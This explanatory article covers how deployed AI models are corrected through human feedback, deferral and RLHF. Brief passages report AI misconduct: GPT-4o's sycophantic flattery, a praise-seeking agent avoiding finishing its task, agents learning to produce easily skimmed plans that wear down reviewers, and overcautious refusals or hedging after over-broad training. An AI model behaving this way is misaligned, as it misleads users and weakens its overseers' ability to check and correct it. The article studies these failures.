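# Human Feedback and Active Learning as Ways to Correct Deployed AI Models

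## What it takes to correct a model already in use

In machine learning, human feedback means people's judgements of a model's behaviour, which developers use to change that behaviour. Developers rely on it before they release a model, but it can also correct a deployed model, one that people or machines are already using. A person who catches such a model in a mistake can fix that one mistake and leave the model unchanged, or can pass the correction on so that the model behaves differently in later cases. Passing the correction on could be more useful, but more has to go right for it to work.

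*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, records a mistake by a deployed chatbot. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the support chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after flying. The same reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. In February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that Air Canada had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The two sides never settled, and the tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars. Fortune recalled the case when a support bot at the software company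 Cursor also went wrong.

Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of software its chatbot was, but suppose it ran on a language model and kept giving other customers the same wrong rule. If the employee only writes to Moffatt, the next customer to ask will get the wrong rule again. The employee could instead have someone add a line to the bot's system prompt, the text that a company places ahead of every conversation, saying that customers cannot apply for a bereavement fare once they have completed their travel. Every later customer should then get the right answer for as long as the line stays in place.

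The developer could instead train the model on the correction, pairing the customer's question with the right answer and adjusting the model until it tends to answer that way. The model may then correctly answer questions it wasn't trained on, such as one about a half-used return ticket. But it may also apply the correction too broadly and start refusing refunds that the airline does grant.

### Weights, policy, fine-tuning and deployment

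A language model is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit acts on the next. A large model has billions of weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by an international group of experts, describes how training sets them. In pre-training, developers run the model on enormous amounts of data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Post-training then refines the result. Much of it is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a narrower set of examples. Developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the model for answers that people prefer.

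The weights determine a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer in each situation. They contain no entry for refunds that an employee could look up and overwrite. In symbols, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces the answer $y$ when it receives the input $x$. The input includes the customer's question, the standing instructions, the conversation so far and any documents that the surrounding software has fetched.

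Suppose that, for a question about refunds after a flight, the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to answers that contain the 90-day rule. The employee's letter to one customer doesn't change that probability. A new line in the instructions changes $x$, which might lower the probability to 0.02. Fine-tuning changes $\theta$, so it can lower the probability even if the instructions stay the same.

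Deployment makes a model available for real use, but people rarely use the model on its own. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker et al., 2026) defines a model as trained parameters (the weights) plus an architecture, and a system as the model plus further components, such as an interface for inputs and outputs. GPT-5 is a model in this sense, and ChatGPT is a system. This distinction affects who can correct which part. An airline may well build its support bot on another company's model. The airline can rewrite the bot's instructions in minutes, but the other company controls the weights, serves the same model to other clients and may see no reason to retrain it over one refund rule.

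A customer who tells such a bot that it has the rule wrong may well get an apology, and the right rule for the rest of the chat. The correction becomes part of the input $x$, and the model's weights stay the same. What a user supplies in this way guides the model's replies, as MIT News' *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* explains, but is gone before the next conversation. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from an AI news outlet, notes that telling a model it did a good job doesn't change its weights either.

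Developers have reasons not to let a deployed model keep learning from its users. If a model updated itself on every user's word, malicious users could easily corrupt it, as Transformer points out. Well-meant corrections can do damage too, because new learning tends to overwrite old learning, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Testing is another reason. Developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and only then deploy it, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*. If the weights keep changing after that, the evaluation no longer describes the model in use. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, therefore count a new round of evaluation and safety checks among the costs of every weight update, and judge these costs prohibitive for many organisations.

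Exceptions include the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, which adapt continuously to their users, and experimental language models built by researchers at MIT and Google, which update some of their own weights as new information comes in. But Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, still present how to make language models in general learn continually as the field's next question.

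### Ways to change a running system

A deployed model's behavior can be changed through its input, its weights, or its answers after it produces them. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, sort 48 techniques for changing a trained model by, among other things, what changes, how long the change lasts and how much of the model it affects. They leave out output filters because these modify neither the model nor its input. The table includes filters because they can still keep a wrong refund rule from reaching a customer.

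| Change | Whom it affects | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the standing instructions | Every user of that product, but nobody who uses the same model elsewhere | No |
| Filtering outputs | Everyone whose answers pass through the filter | No |
| Storing a memory | One user, or everyone whose system reads the same store | No |
| Returning to an earlier version | Everyone who was using the newer version | Yes, back to an older saved set |
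| Retraining, including fine-tuning | Everyone who uses the retrained version | Yes, to new values |

Instructions are quick to edit, but a single line can do a good deal of harm. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, added a line to the instructions of its programming tool Claude Code that capped the length of answers. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no problem. But in combination with other prompt changes, the line lowered the quality of the tool's coding, and the company removed it four days later. The line affected three Claude models inside the tool, but not customers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface, because it was part of the product and not of the models.

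A filter could stop every reply that mentions the 90-day rule. But the model would still produce them, and the customer would get a blocked message or a stock phrase instead of the correct rule.

A memory is a store of notes kept outside the model, and relevant notes are added to the model's input in later conversations. A chatbot that seems to remember a user relies on such notes. Tablan and colleagues, who work for a company that makes memory software, describe a store shared by many AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. After each case, the agent writes a short rule that every agent connected to the store can find. One customer's correction could then reach all the other customers without changing the model's weights, provided the search finds the right note when someone asks.

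A company can correct a bad update by returning to an earlier version of the model. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it told people what pleased them at the expense of what was true or good for them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company edited the model's standing instructions late on a Sunday night to limit the harm quickly, and on Monday began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Such a return also discards whatever was good in the update, and it can't fix an error that was there from the start, such as a refund rule the bot has always had wrong.

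Retraining is the only one of these changes that writes a new correction into the weights, and it doesn't have to change all of them. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a developer freezes the original weights and trains a small added set. Google lets business customers adapt its Gemini models this way, according to Transformer, so an airline could have its own version while everyone else keeps the original.

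Developers combine these methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes them gathering user feedback after release, then fine-tuning the model further and giving it access to outside databases of recent facts. A refund rule fits in a sentence, so an instruction or a database entry is probably the better tool for it. Training on human judgements appeals mainly when nobody can write the rule down. For example, most people can tell a tactful reply to a bereaved customer from a clumsy one, but few could explain what separates them.

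### Five conditions

The hope behind this kind of training is that a deployed model will keep behaving as intended as long as people keep judging what it does and developers keep training on those judgements. For that to happen, a correction that starts with the person who encountered an error has to change how the model behaves towards other people. This requires five conditions.

1. Someone notices the error. Moffatt had no reason to doubt the chatbot, and the Civil Resolution Tribunal found it reasonable to rely on the reply even though it linked to a page that contradicted it. Almost three months passed between the wrong answer and the employee's admission. A customer who read the same answer and never put in a claim would not have found out at all.

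2. Their report says truly what was wrong. "Misleading words" tells a developer that there was a fault, but leaves open whether it lay in the number of days or in the promise to people who had already flown. One message can also mix several things together. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) presents a method that splits a user's feedback into its smallest parts and asks of each whether it calls for a general change, a change under certain conditions, or none. "You can't claim after the flight" should alter what every customer is told. "Give me the amounts in euros" should alter answers only for people who want euros, and "now find me a hotel" should alter nothing.

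3. The informative cases reach training. The employee who answered Moffatt acted as an error handler, someone who repairs the case at hand, and would have become a teacher only once the correction changed how the bot treated later customers. A busy support desk may produce far more conversations than its staff can review, so somebody or something has to select. Active learning hands part of that choice to the learning system, which picks the cases to ask people about.

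4. What training rewards matches what was meant. Training needs something measurable to aim at, and the measure can part ways with the intention. If the developer rewards answers that customers rate highly, the wrong refund rule may well beat the right one, because it is more welcome news. Moffatt might have given it a thumbs-up on the day.

5. The change spreads to similar cases, lasts, and breaks nothing else. The bot should get the rule right when a customer asks in French or describes the situation without the word "bereavement", and it should still do so after the next update. It should also go on granting the claims that are valid. A loss of earlier good behaviour through an update is a regression, and the risk grows with repetition: in the self-updating models that MIT News describes, performance on earlier tasks slowly declines as the model adapts again and again.

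Because each condition depends on the ones before it, small shortfalls add up. If each of the five held for nine in ten of the errors that met the earlier ones, only about 59 per cent of errors would end in a sound correction ($0.9^5 \approx 0.59$). The real figure could be higher, since a common error gives people many chances to notice and report it. But repetition helps only if the reports are right. If a hundred customers prefer a pleasant wrong answer, their feedback will push the model further towards it than one customer's could.

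## The human as teacher and the human as error handler

The employee who answered Moffatt was an error handler, not a teacher. The difference is whether the person's input changes how the model behaves on later cases.

The test compares what happens with what would have happened without the person. Let $q$ be a later customer's question. The person taught the model something if, for some later question and some answer $y$,

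$$p_{\text{with input}}(y \mid q) \neq p_{\text{without input}}(y \mid q).$$

The difference may come from new weights or from a new line in the instructions, since either one changes the answer the next customer gets. It need not be an improvement, so someone who passes on a wrong correction still counts as a teacher.

### Four hard cases

A user who gets a useless answer and rewords the request has usually only handled an error. The second answer may be better, but the next person who types the original words will get the same kind of useless answer. If the developer collects such conversations and trains the model to treat the first wording like the second, the user also becomes a teacher, probably without knowing it.

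A moderator who removes posts that a model wrongly let through is only an error handler if every decision is stored in a database that nobody opens. Someone could use those decisions to teach the model, but nobody has yet.

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed a similar real case. For three months, eight tutors on a university statistics course reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and the course's 159 students, commenting on at least five conversations a week. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before letting them affect students, so the assistant was changed only once, in week nine, when the researchers turned the recurring complaints into a new system prompt. It told the assistant to keep its explanations of context short and to give away less in its hints. Until then, the tutors had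 not been teaching the assistant, and they were mostly not handling errors either, because the conversations they read were already over. In the first workshop, seven of the eight said it was unclear what effect their comments had, and the doubt persisted after the prompt changed.

A user who presses thumbs-down can also be neither a teacher nor an error handler. The click doesn't correct the answer, and the model learns nothing from it if the company only counts clicks to measure satisfaction. If the developer trains the model on the click, the user is a teacher but provides very little information.

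The last case is a reviewer who approves every action an AI agent proposes. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the tool's permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the figure doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. A reviewer who did approve everything unread would handle no errors, but could still be a teacher. If the developer counts each approval as a success, the approvals train the agent to keep doing whatever it did.

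Whether a person acts as a teacher or an error handler depends on how their input is used, and one person can fill both roles within a minute. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes a customer-support system that shows a staff member two suggested replies during a live conversation. The staff member marks the better one, records whether they used it, judges whether the documents behind it were relevant, and adds anything missing. The customer gets help right away. A human expert and a language model then check the annotations for conflicts before the developers use them for training. Robot operators who take over the controls can similarly fill both roles.

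### Gates, switches and control

Most writing about people and AI systems sorts human involvement by something other than teaching and error handling. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify it by the person's place in the causal chain leading to a decision. Involvement is constitutive if the system can't produce a decision without the person, who works like a gate, as when a computer acts only after a human approves. It is corrective if the system decides by default and the person can stop or change the result, like a switch, as when a computer acts unless a human vetoes it within a set time.

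This distinction concerns what happens to a decision if the person does nothing. The test for teachers concerns what happens to later decisions if the person does something. All four combinations occur:

| | Error handler | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | A clerk must approve each refund, and nobody uses the record of refusals | A support worker must choose which suggested reply to send, and the choices go into training |
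| Switch | An operator stops a warehouse robot that is about to hit a shelf | A reviewer reads last week's conversations, and the developer retrains the model on the faults found |

Baum and Laux include teaching under what they call asynchronous correction, in which a person reviews a system's past work and intervenes in its future behaviour, for example by triggering retraining. They class this as corrective, along with the operator who stops the robot, because in both cases the system would have acted without the person. A company can therefore report truthfully that a human signs off on every decision, or can override any of them, without having any way to reduce the system's errors over time.

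In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight from systemic oversight. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report for one patient does real-time oversight, while a designer who notices declining performance across many patients and retrains the system does systemic oversight. Systemic oversight is broader than teaching, since it includes changes to the task, the staff or the organisation. For example, a hospital that responds to errors by hiring a second radiologist makes its service safer without changing the model.

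Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, classify systems by who is in control. They reserve "human-in-the-loop" for systems in which the AI decides and people advise, as when a video service chooses what to recommend and viewers correct it. They use "AI-in-the-loop" for systems in which a person decides and the AI advises, as when a physician prescribes steroids to a diabetic patient with a knee injury and the AI suggests reconsidering. Baum and Laux, however, use "human-in-the-loop" for gates, which would include a physician who has to choose the treatment. The phrase can therefore mean either that the AI decides or that a person does, and in both usages the model may or may not learn.

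Who makes the decision affects what can go wrong with teaching. Natarajan and colleagues point out that when the AI decides and people guide it, an adversary can give it bad advice, so the developer has to work out how much to trust each adviser. The physician's reply that the patient is in acute pain raises a different problem. It settles today's prescription, but it could mislead a model that learned from it without learning about the pain.

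### Teaching as a skill

In *Machine Teaching*, Simard, Amershi and colleagues (2017), then at Microsoft, proposed a discipline aimed at making the teacher more productive, whereas machine learning research aims to improve the learner, meaning the algorithm. They define a teacher as someone who transfers knowledge of a concept to a learning machine, and list several ways to do it: selecting examples, labeling them, stating how the labels relate to one another, supplying features (properties of an example that the model can use) and breaking a concept into simpler ones.

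For the refund bot, a teacher might look for conversations about half-used tickets, label which claims are valid, and split "valid claim" into "has the passenger flown?" and "does the fare allow a refund?" Labelling matters because people often can't state the rule they judge by. Simard and colleagues note that people who could state the rule could write it as a program and would not need machine learning.

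Teachers make mistakes in all of these activities. Simard and colleagues call these mistakes bugs and compare fixing them to debugging software, because the teacher inspects the result, edits what the machine has been given, then trains and tests it again. Teachers also sometimes change their idea of a category. Someone building a classifier for gardening websites may first count botanical gardens as gardening and later decide against it. If pages are labeled only "gardening" or "not gardening", the teacher has to find and relabel every page about botanical gardens. Giving those pages their own label from the start would let the teacher change only how that label relates to "gardening". Separate labels would also help an airline that changes its refund policy, because every earlier correction based on the old policy becomes wrong.

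Teachers also learn from seeing what their corrections do. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes interactive machine learning, in which each piece of input changes the model immediately, in one respect and by a small amount. In Crayons, for example, users trained a program to pick out an object in a picture, such as a hand, by painting over some of its pixels and some of the background. The program redrew its guess after each round, and users then painted where it was wrong. A person who corrects a deployed language model rarely sees what the correction did. The update may arrive weeks later, mixed with corrections from thousands of other people, and the statistics tutors' complaints suggest how discouraging that can be.

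Even with quick updates, people don't always teach in the way an algorithm assumes. Amershi and colleagues describe an experiment in which users trained a simulated robot to bake a cake by rewarding what it had just done. Some instead rewarded objects they wanted it to use next, such as an empty bowl. The robot learned significantly better once the researchers changed the interface and the algorithm to accept this guidance. In other experiments, people gave more praise than criticism. This may lead an agent that tries to collect as much praise as possible over time to avoid finishing its task, presumably because finishing ends the praise.

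### When to hand a case to a person

Deferral means passing a case to a person instead of letting the model decide it. Suppose the model's chance of getting case $x$ wrong is $e_M(x)$, the person's is $e_H(x)$, and a review costs $c$, measured in errors. A cost of 0.10 means that the organisation minds ten reviews as much as one error. It should defer when

$$e_M(x) > e_H(x) + c.$$

Suppose the model has a 0.20 chance of error, the person has a 0.05 chance, and each review counts as 0.10 of an error. Asking the person then adds up to 0.15, which is less than the model's 0.20, so the case should go to the person. Over 100 such cases, the person would make about 5 errors instead of the model's 20, and the reviews would count as another 10, for a net reduction of 5. If each review counted as more than 0.15 of an error, the model should decide, even though the person is only a quarter as likely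 to be wrong.

Research on deferral uses several versions of this rule. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, leave out the review cost and defer if the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) suggests a cost equal to a penalty for the expert's error plus a fixed fee. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds each expert's own fee to the expected loss and picks the expert with the lowest total.

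The system has to estimate these probabilities. The simplest approach uses only the model's confidence and defers whenever it is low. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, 2023) explains that this can waste people's time, because a case that is hard for the model may be just as hard for them. Suppose the model errs on a blurred scan with probability 0.40 and a radiologist with probability 0.38. Deferral by confidence would send this scan to the radiologist ahead of the earlier case, where the model errs with probability 0.20. But with a review cost of 0.10, the expected cost of the blurred scan is 0.48 if the radiologist reviews it and 0.40 if the model decides alone. The radiologist's time is better spent on the earlier case, even though the model is more confident there.

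Learned deferral trains on records of people's answers as well as the correct ones, so that the system can estimate where people do better than the model. Developers can also train the model and the deferral rule together. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes a method with a setting that gives less weight to examples the expert gets right, which steers the model towards those the expert gets wrong.

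Leitão notes that this specialisation makes the model poor at the cases it usually hands over, so it can't cover for reviewers who are away. The standard methods also need a prediction from every reviewer on every training case, which few workplaces have, and they don't account for how much work people can take on. As a result, a team's best reviewer may spend the morning on cases that anyone could have decided and have no time left for the hard ones.

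People's error rates also change during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. In the worked example, if tiredness raises the person's chance of error from 0.05 to 0.12, the expected loss from asking is 0.22 and the model should keep the case. Mou and colleagues built a system that accounts for these changes, partly by tracking whether the expert's recent answers were right. On chest X-rays, it raised a standard score for telling sick from healthy patients, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, from 0.79 to 0.84. But the expert was simulated, and the researchers exaggerated the daily decline to make differences between methods visible, so a hospital might gain less. The system can also measure the expert's performance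 only on deferred cases, so if it rarely defers, it can't detect when the expert has recovered.

Deferral alone, like error handling, deals with one case at a time, though it prevents the error instead of fixing it. The person settles the case, but the model will defer the next one like it, which will take just as much human effort. If the developer also trains the model on the person's answers, its chance of error may fall from 0.20 to below 0.15, low enough that it no longer needs to defer such cases.

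### What each role does to the number of errors

Suppose a model decides 10,000 cases a day and gets 2% of them, or 200, wrong. Reviewers catch 60% of these errors and repair them in time, but the other 80 get through. If nobody teaches the model, 80 errors will keep getting through each day, or about 29,000 a year, and the cost of reviewing will continue too.

Now suppose the developer trains the model on the reviewers' corrections and this halves the error rate.

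| | Errors per day | Repaired in time | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error handling alone | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| Teaching alone, after the rate has halved | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Both, after the rate has halved | 100 | 60 | 40 |

Teaching alone does worse here than error handling alone, even after a very successful update. To do better, the update would have to bring the error rate below 0.8%. Because the model is taught only after it makes an error, that error still causes harm unless someone also repairs it.

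Combining the two roles works best, but progress probably slows as corrections become fewer. Reviewers supplied 120 corrections a day before the update and supply 60 after it. Another halving would leave 30, and the remaining errors may well be unusual ones that are harder to generalize from. Errors that reviewers miss produce no corrections, and errors that users cannot see may continue at their old rate while the visible ones disappear.

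### Is error handling the lesser role?

Error handlers can work for years without lowering a model's error rate, but their work has advantages that teaching lacks. It takes effect at once, and it doesn't depend on the model learning the right general lesson. A clerk who pays a refund that the model wrongly refused doesn't need to know why the model refused it, and the payment can't make the model worse at anything else. When an agent is about to delete a customer's database, stopping it matters far more than what it might learn from the deletion. Error handlers also find many of the mistakes that teachers later use. A company whose model makes serious errors can therefore postpone teaching more safely than it can stop handling those errors.

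The more serious objection is that error handling depends on people's attention, which tends to fade as the model improves. Bainbridge described this problem in factories and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Studies of vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Operators who only monitor a process also lose the skill of running it, yet they have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and they need more skill than normal. They may have to act suddenly, without the preparation of operators who ran a plant by hand, who might come in a quarter of an hour or more before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing.

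Bainbridge also saw a difficulty in asking a person to check that an automatic controller is working properly when the company installed it because it does the work better than a person. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

In the example above, a drop in reviewers' attention could cancel the whole benefit of teaching. If the model's error rate halves to 1% but bored reviewers catch only 20% of errors instead of 60%, 80 errors a day get through, the same as before. Real reviewers' attention may not drop that far, but a company that tracked only the model's error rate wouldn't know if it did.

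Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that supervising them erodes a person's ability to supervise. The supervisor must approve one request after another while plans, tool calls and intermediate results arrive faster than anyone can review them. Many stop paying close attention. Mitchell and colleagues add a danger that was absent from Bainbridge's plants, where the controllers didn't learn from the operators. Tired people may approve a plan because its explanation reads fluently. If developers treat those approvals as evidence of success in training, tired reviewers will teach the model to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next reviewer even less careful.

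Mitchell and colleagues present this as a potential loop and don't measure it in a deployed agent. Their evidence that oversight skills decline is also mixed, and includes developers' accounts of their own boredom and research on other uses of AI, such as essay writing. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise.

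Users show some signs of adapting. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an analysis by Anthropic in which experienced users approved fewer steps one by one but interrupted the agent more often. In Baum and Laux's terms, they had moved from gate to switch. This could be a better use of limited attention if they interrupt at the right moments, but a count of interruptions can't show whether they do.

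Researchers have proposed several ways to preserve people's attention and skill. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice. Mitchell and colleagues propose breaks, rotation between tasks, grouping related actions for a single review, and asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the agent's.

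They also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, since they would stop trusting it, so planted errors should probably be few. If reviewers catch 12 out of 20, the company has a rough estimate of the catch rate, which the example assumed was 60%. The company could also exclude from training any approvals a reviewer gave in a session where they missed a planted error.

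## How preference comparisons change a model

A support worker who picks the better of two suggested replies makes a preference comparison. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses many such choices to update a model's weights. Developers sample several answers to the same request and ask people which they prefer. They train a reward model to predict those choices, then train the model that writes the answers, called the policy, to produce ones the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

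In RLHF, the policy learns from a reward model rather than directly from people. The reward model can score millions of answers that nobody has read, which makes RLHF affordable, but the policy also learns the reward model's errors.

### From button presses to comparisons

Some early systems learned from scores instead of comparisons. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had nine people, four of them with no background in computer science, train a program to play Tetris. After each piece landed, the trainer could send a positive or negative signal. The program learned to predict that signal from how a placement changed the board, for example by leaving a hole, and then chose the placement with the highest predicted signal. By the third game it was clearing about 66 lines a game. Knox and Stone compared it with four programs that learned without a trainer, and three of those played at random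 for their first hundred games.

But 66 lines was also roughly the program's peak, while the best of the others eventually cleared more than 580,000. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could teach the program any more. Knox and Stone suspected that the problem was how the program updated its predictions. They also noted that scores in general are difficult to learn from because people raise their standards as a learner improves, so a move that earns praise in the first game may earn none in the third.

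Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people for comparisons instead of scores because people gave comparisons more consistently, and comparing doesn't require keeping a steady scale. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which was better. Each answer took three to five seconds. A reward model learned from the choices while the policy trained on the reward model's predictions, so people judged less than 1% of what the policy did.

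Simulated robots trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as those trained on the task's true score. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were mixed. In Qbert, the policy never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the policy beat an algorithm trained on the real score because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. The researchers also used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do backflips in under an hour, a task for which it was unclear how to write a score.

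Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Most of their prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions of InstructGPT on a public test page, so the researchers were partly correcting a model already in use. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers, which OpenAI used to fine-tune GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts. For each of another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers, and a ranking of nine contains 36 comparisons. Finally, OpenAI trained the policy on 31,000 prompts without human labels, using the reward model to score its answers.

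The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The reinforcement learning for the largest model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Contractors who had produced none of the training data, but came from the same agencies, liked the results about as much. Nobody asked the customers who had written the prompts which answers they preferred.

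### From choices to a score

Suppose the reward model gives answer $A$ the score $r_A$ and answer $B$ the score $r_B$. RLHF usually relies on a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The left side is the chance that a person prefers $A$ to $B$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A difference of 1.1 gives 75%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score would not change the predictions. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often the stronger one wins.

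Developers often build the reward model from a language model by replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust its weights to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. For a request $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, training reduces the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big).$$

The loss is 0.29 when the reward model scores the preferred answer 1.1 points above the other answer, and 1.39 when it scores it 1.1 points below. The comparisons the model gets wrong therefore have the most influence on training.

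The gap in reward reflects how reliably people choose one answer over another, not how much better that answer is. Suppose 75 people in 100 prefer one reply to its rival for its friendly opening, and in a separate comparison 75 in 100 prefer a reply because it gets the refund rule right. Both replies get a reward 1.1 higher than their rivals', although only the second saves customers money. Lambert notes in his book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a preferred answer needn't be correct, only better than the alternatives shown, and that a model can learn something even when every answer is wrong.

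The formula also assumes that everyone judges by the same scale. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that people differ in expertise, attention and values, and that ignoring this can bias the reward model. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on judgments from most of the contractors predicted the choices of the rest about 70% of the time, nearly as well as another contractor would have. But usually only one person judged each comparison, so Ouyang and colleagues had little way to tell differences in taste from mistakes. Christiano and colleagues roughly allowed for mistakes by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time.

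A reward model can also learn to apply the developers' instructions too broadly. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that too many factors were involved to say, and listed several. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it answered this way because they had told contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty.

### Why the old answer survives

Once the reward model is ready, the developer wants answers with high scores, but not at any price. The reward model has seen only a certain range of answers, and far outside that range its scores may mean little. RLHF therefore charges the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the one fine-tuned on sample answers:

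$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the policy hasn't changed and grows as its probabilities move away from the reference. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

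At the best policy, shifting a sliver of probability from one answer to another can't bring any gain. That is only possible if $r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ has the same value for every answer. Solving for $\pi$ gives the optimum:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, and $Z(x)$ scales the results so that they add up to one.

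A hypothetical refund bot gives a wrong rule with probability 0.9 and the right one with probability 0.1. The reward model scores the wrong answer 0 and the right one 1.

| $\beta$ | Weight of the wrong answer | Weight of the right answer | New probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.1 × 7.39 = 0.739 | 0.739 / 1.639 ≈ 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.1 × 148.4 = 14.84 | 14.84 / 15.74 ≈ 0.94 |

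With $\beta$ at 0.5, the bot still gives the wrong rule more often than the right one, even though the reward model ranks the two correctly and training has worked perfectly. With $\beta$ at 0.2, about 570 of every 10,000 customers who ask will still get the wrong rule. Raising the probability of the right rule to 1 would add 0.057 to the average reward but about 0.069 to the penalty, so removing those errors would lower the objective.

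RLHF therefore shifts probabilities and doesn't delete a behaviour. A lower $\beta$ shifts them further, and at about 0.088 the probability of the wrong answer would fall to one in 10,000. But a lower $\beta$ also amplifies the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model overrates a bad answer by 1, the odds of that answer rise about sevenfold when $\beta$ is 0.5, and more than 80,000-fold when it is 0.088.

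The starting probability matters as much as the reward. If the right answer had begun at 0.001 instead of 0.1, a $\beta$ of 0.2 would raise it only to about 0.13, and an answer that starts at zero stays at zero. This is one reason to fine-tune on sample answers first. The right rule may never appear if people only choose between the bot's own replies, but someone who writes it out can make it likely enough for comparisons to strengthen.

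InstructGPT could still write toxic text after preference training. When the researchers told it to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but when they told it to be toxic, its outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's. This was partly because the contractors had put helpfulness to the user first during training, which taught the model to obey.

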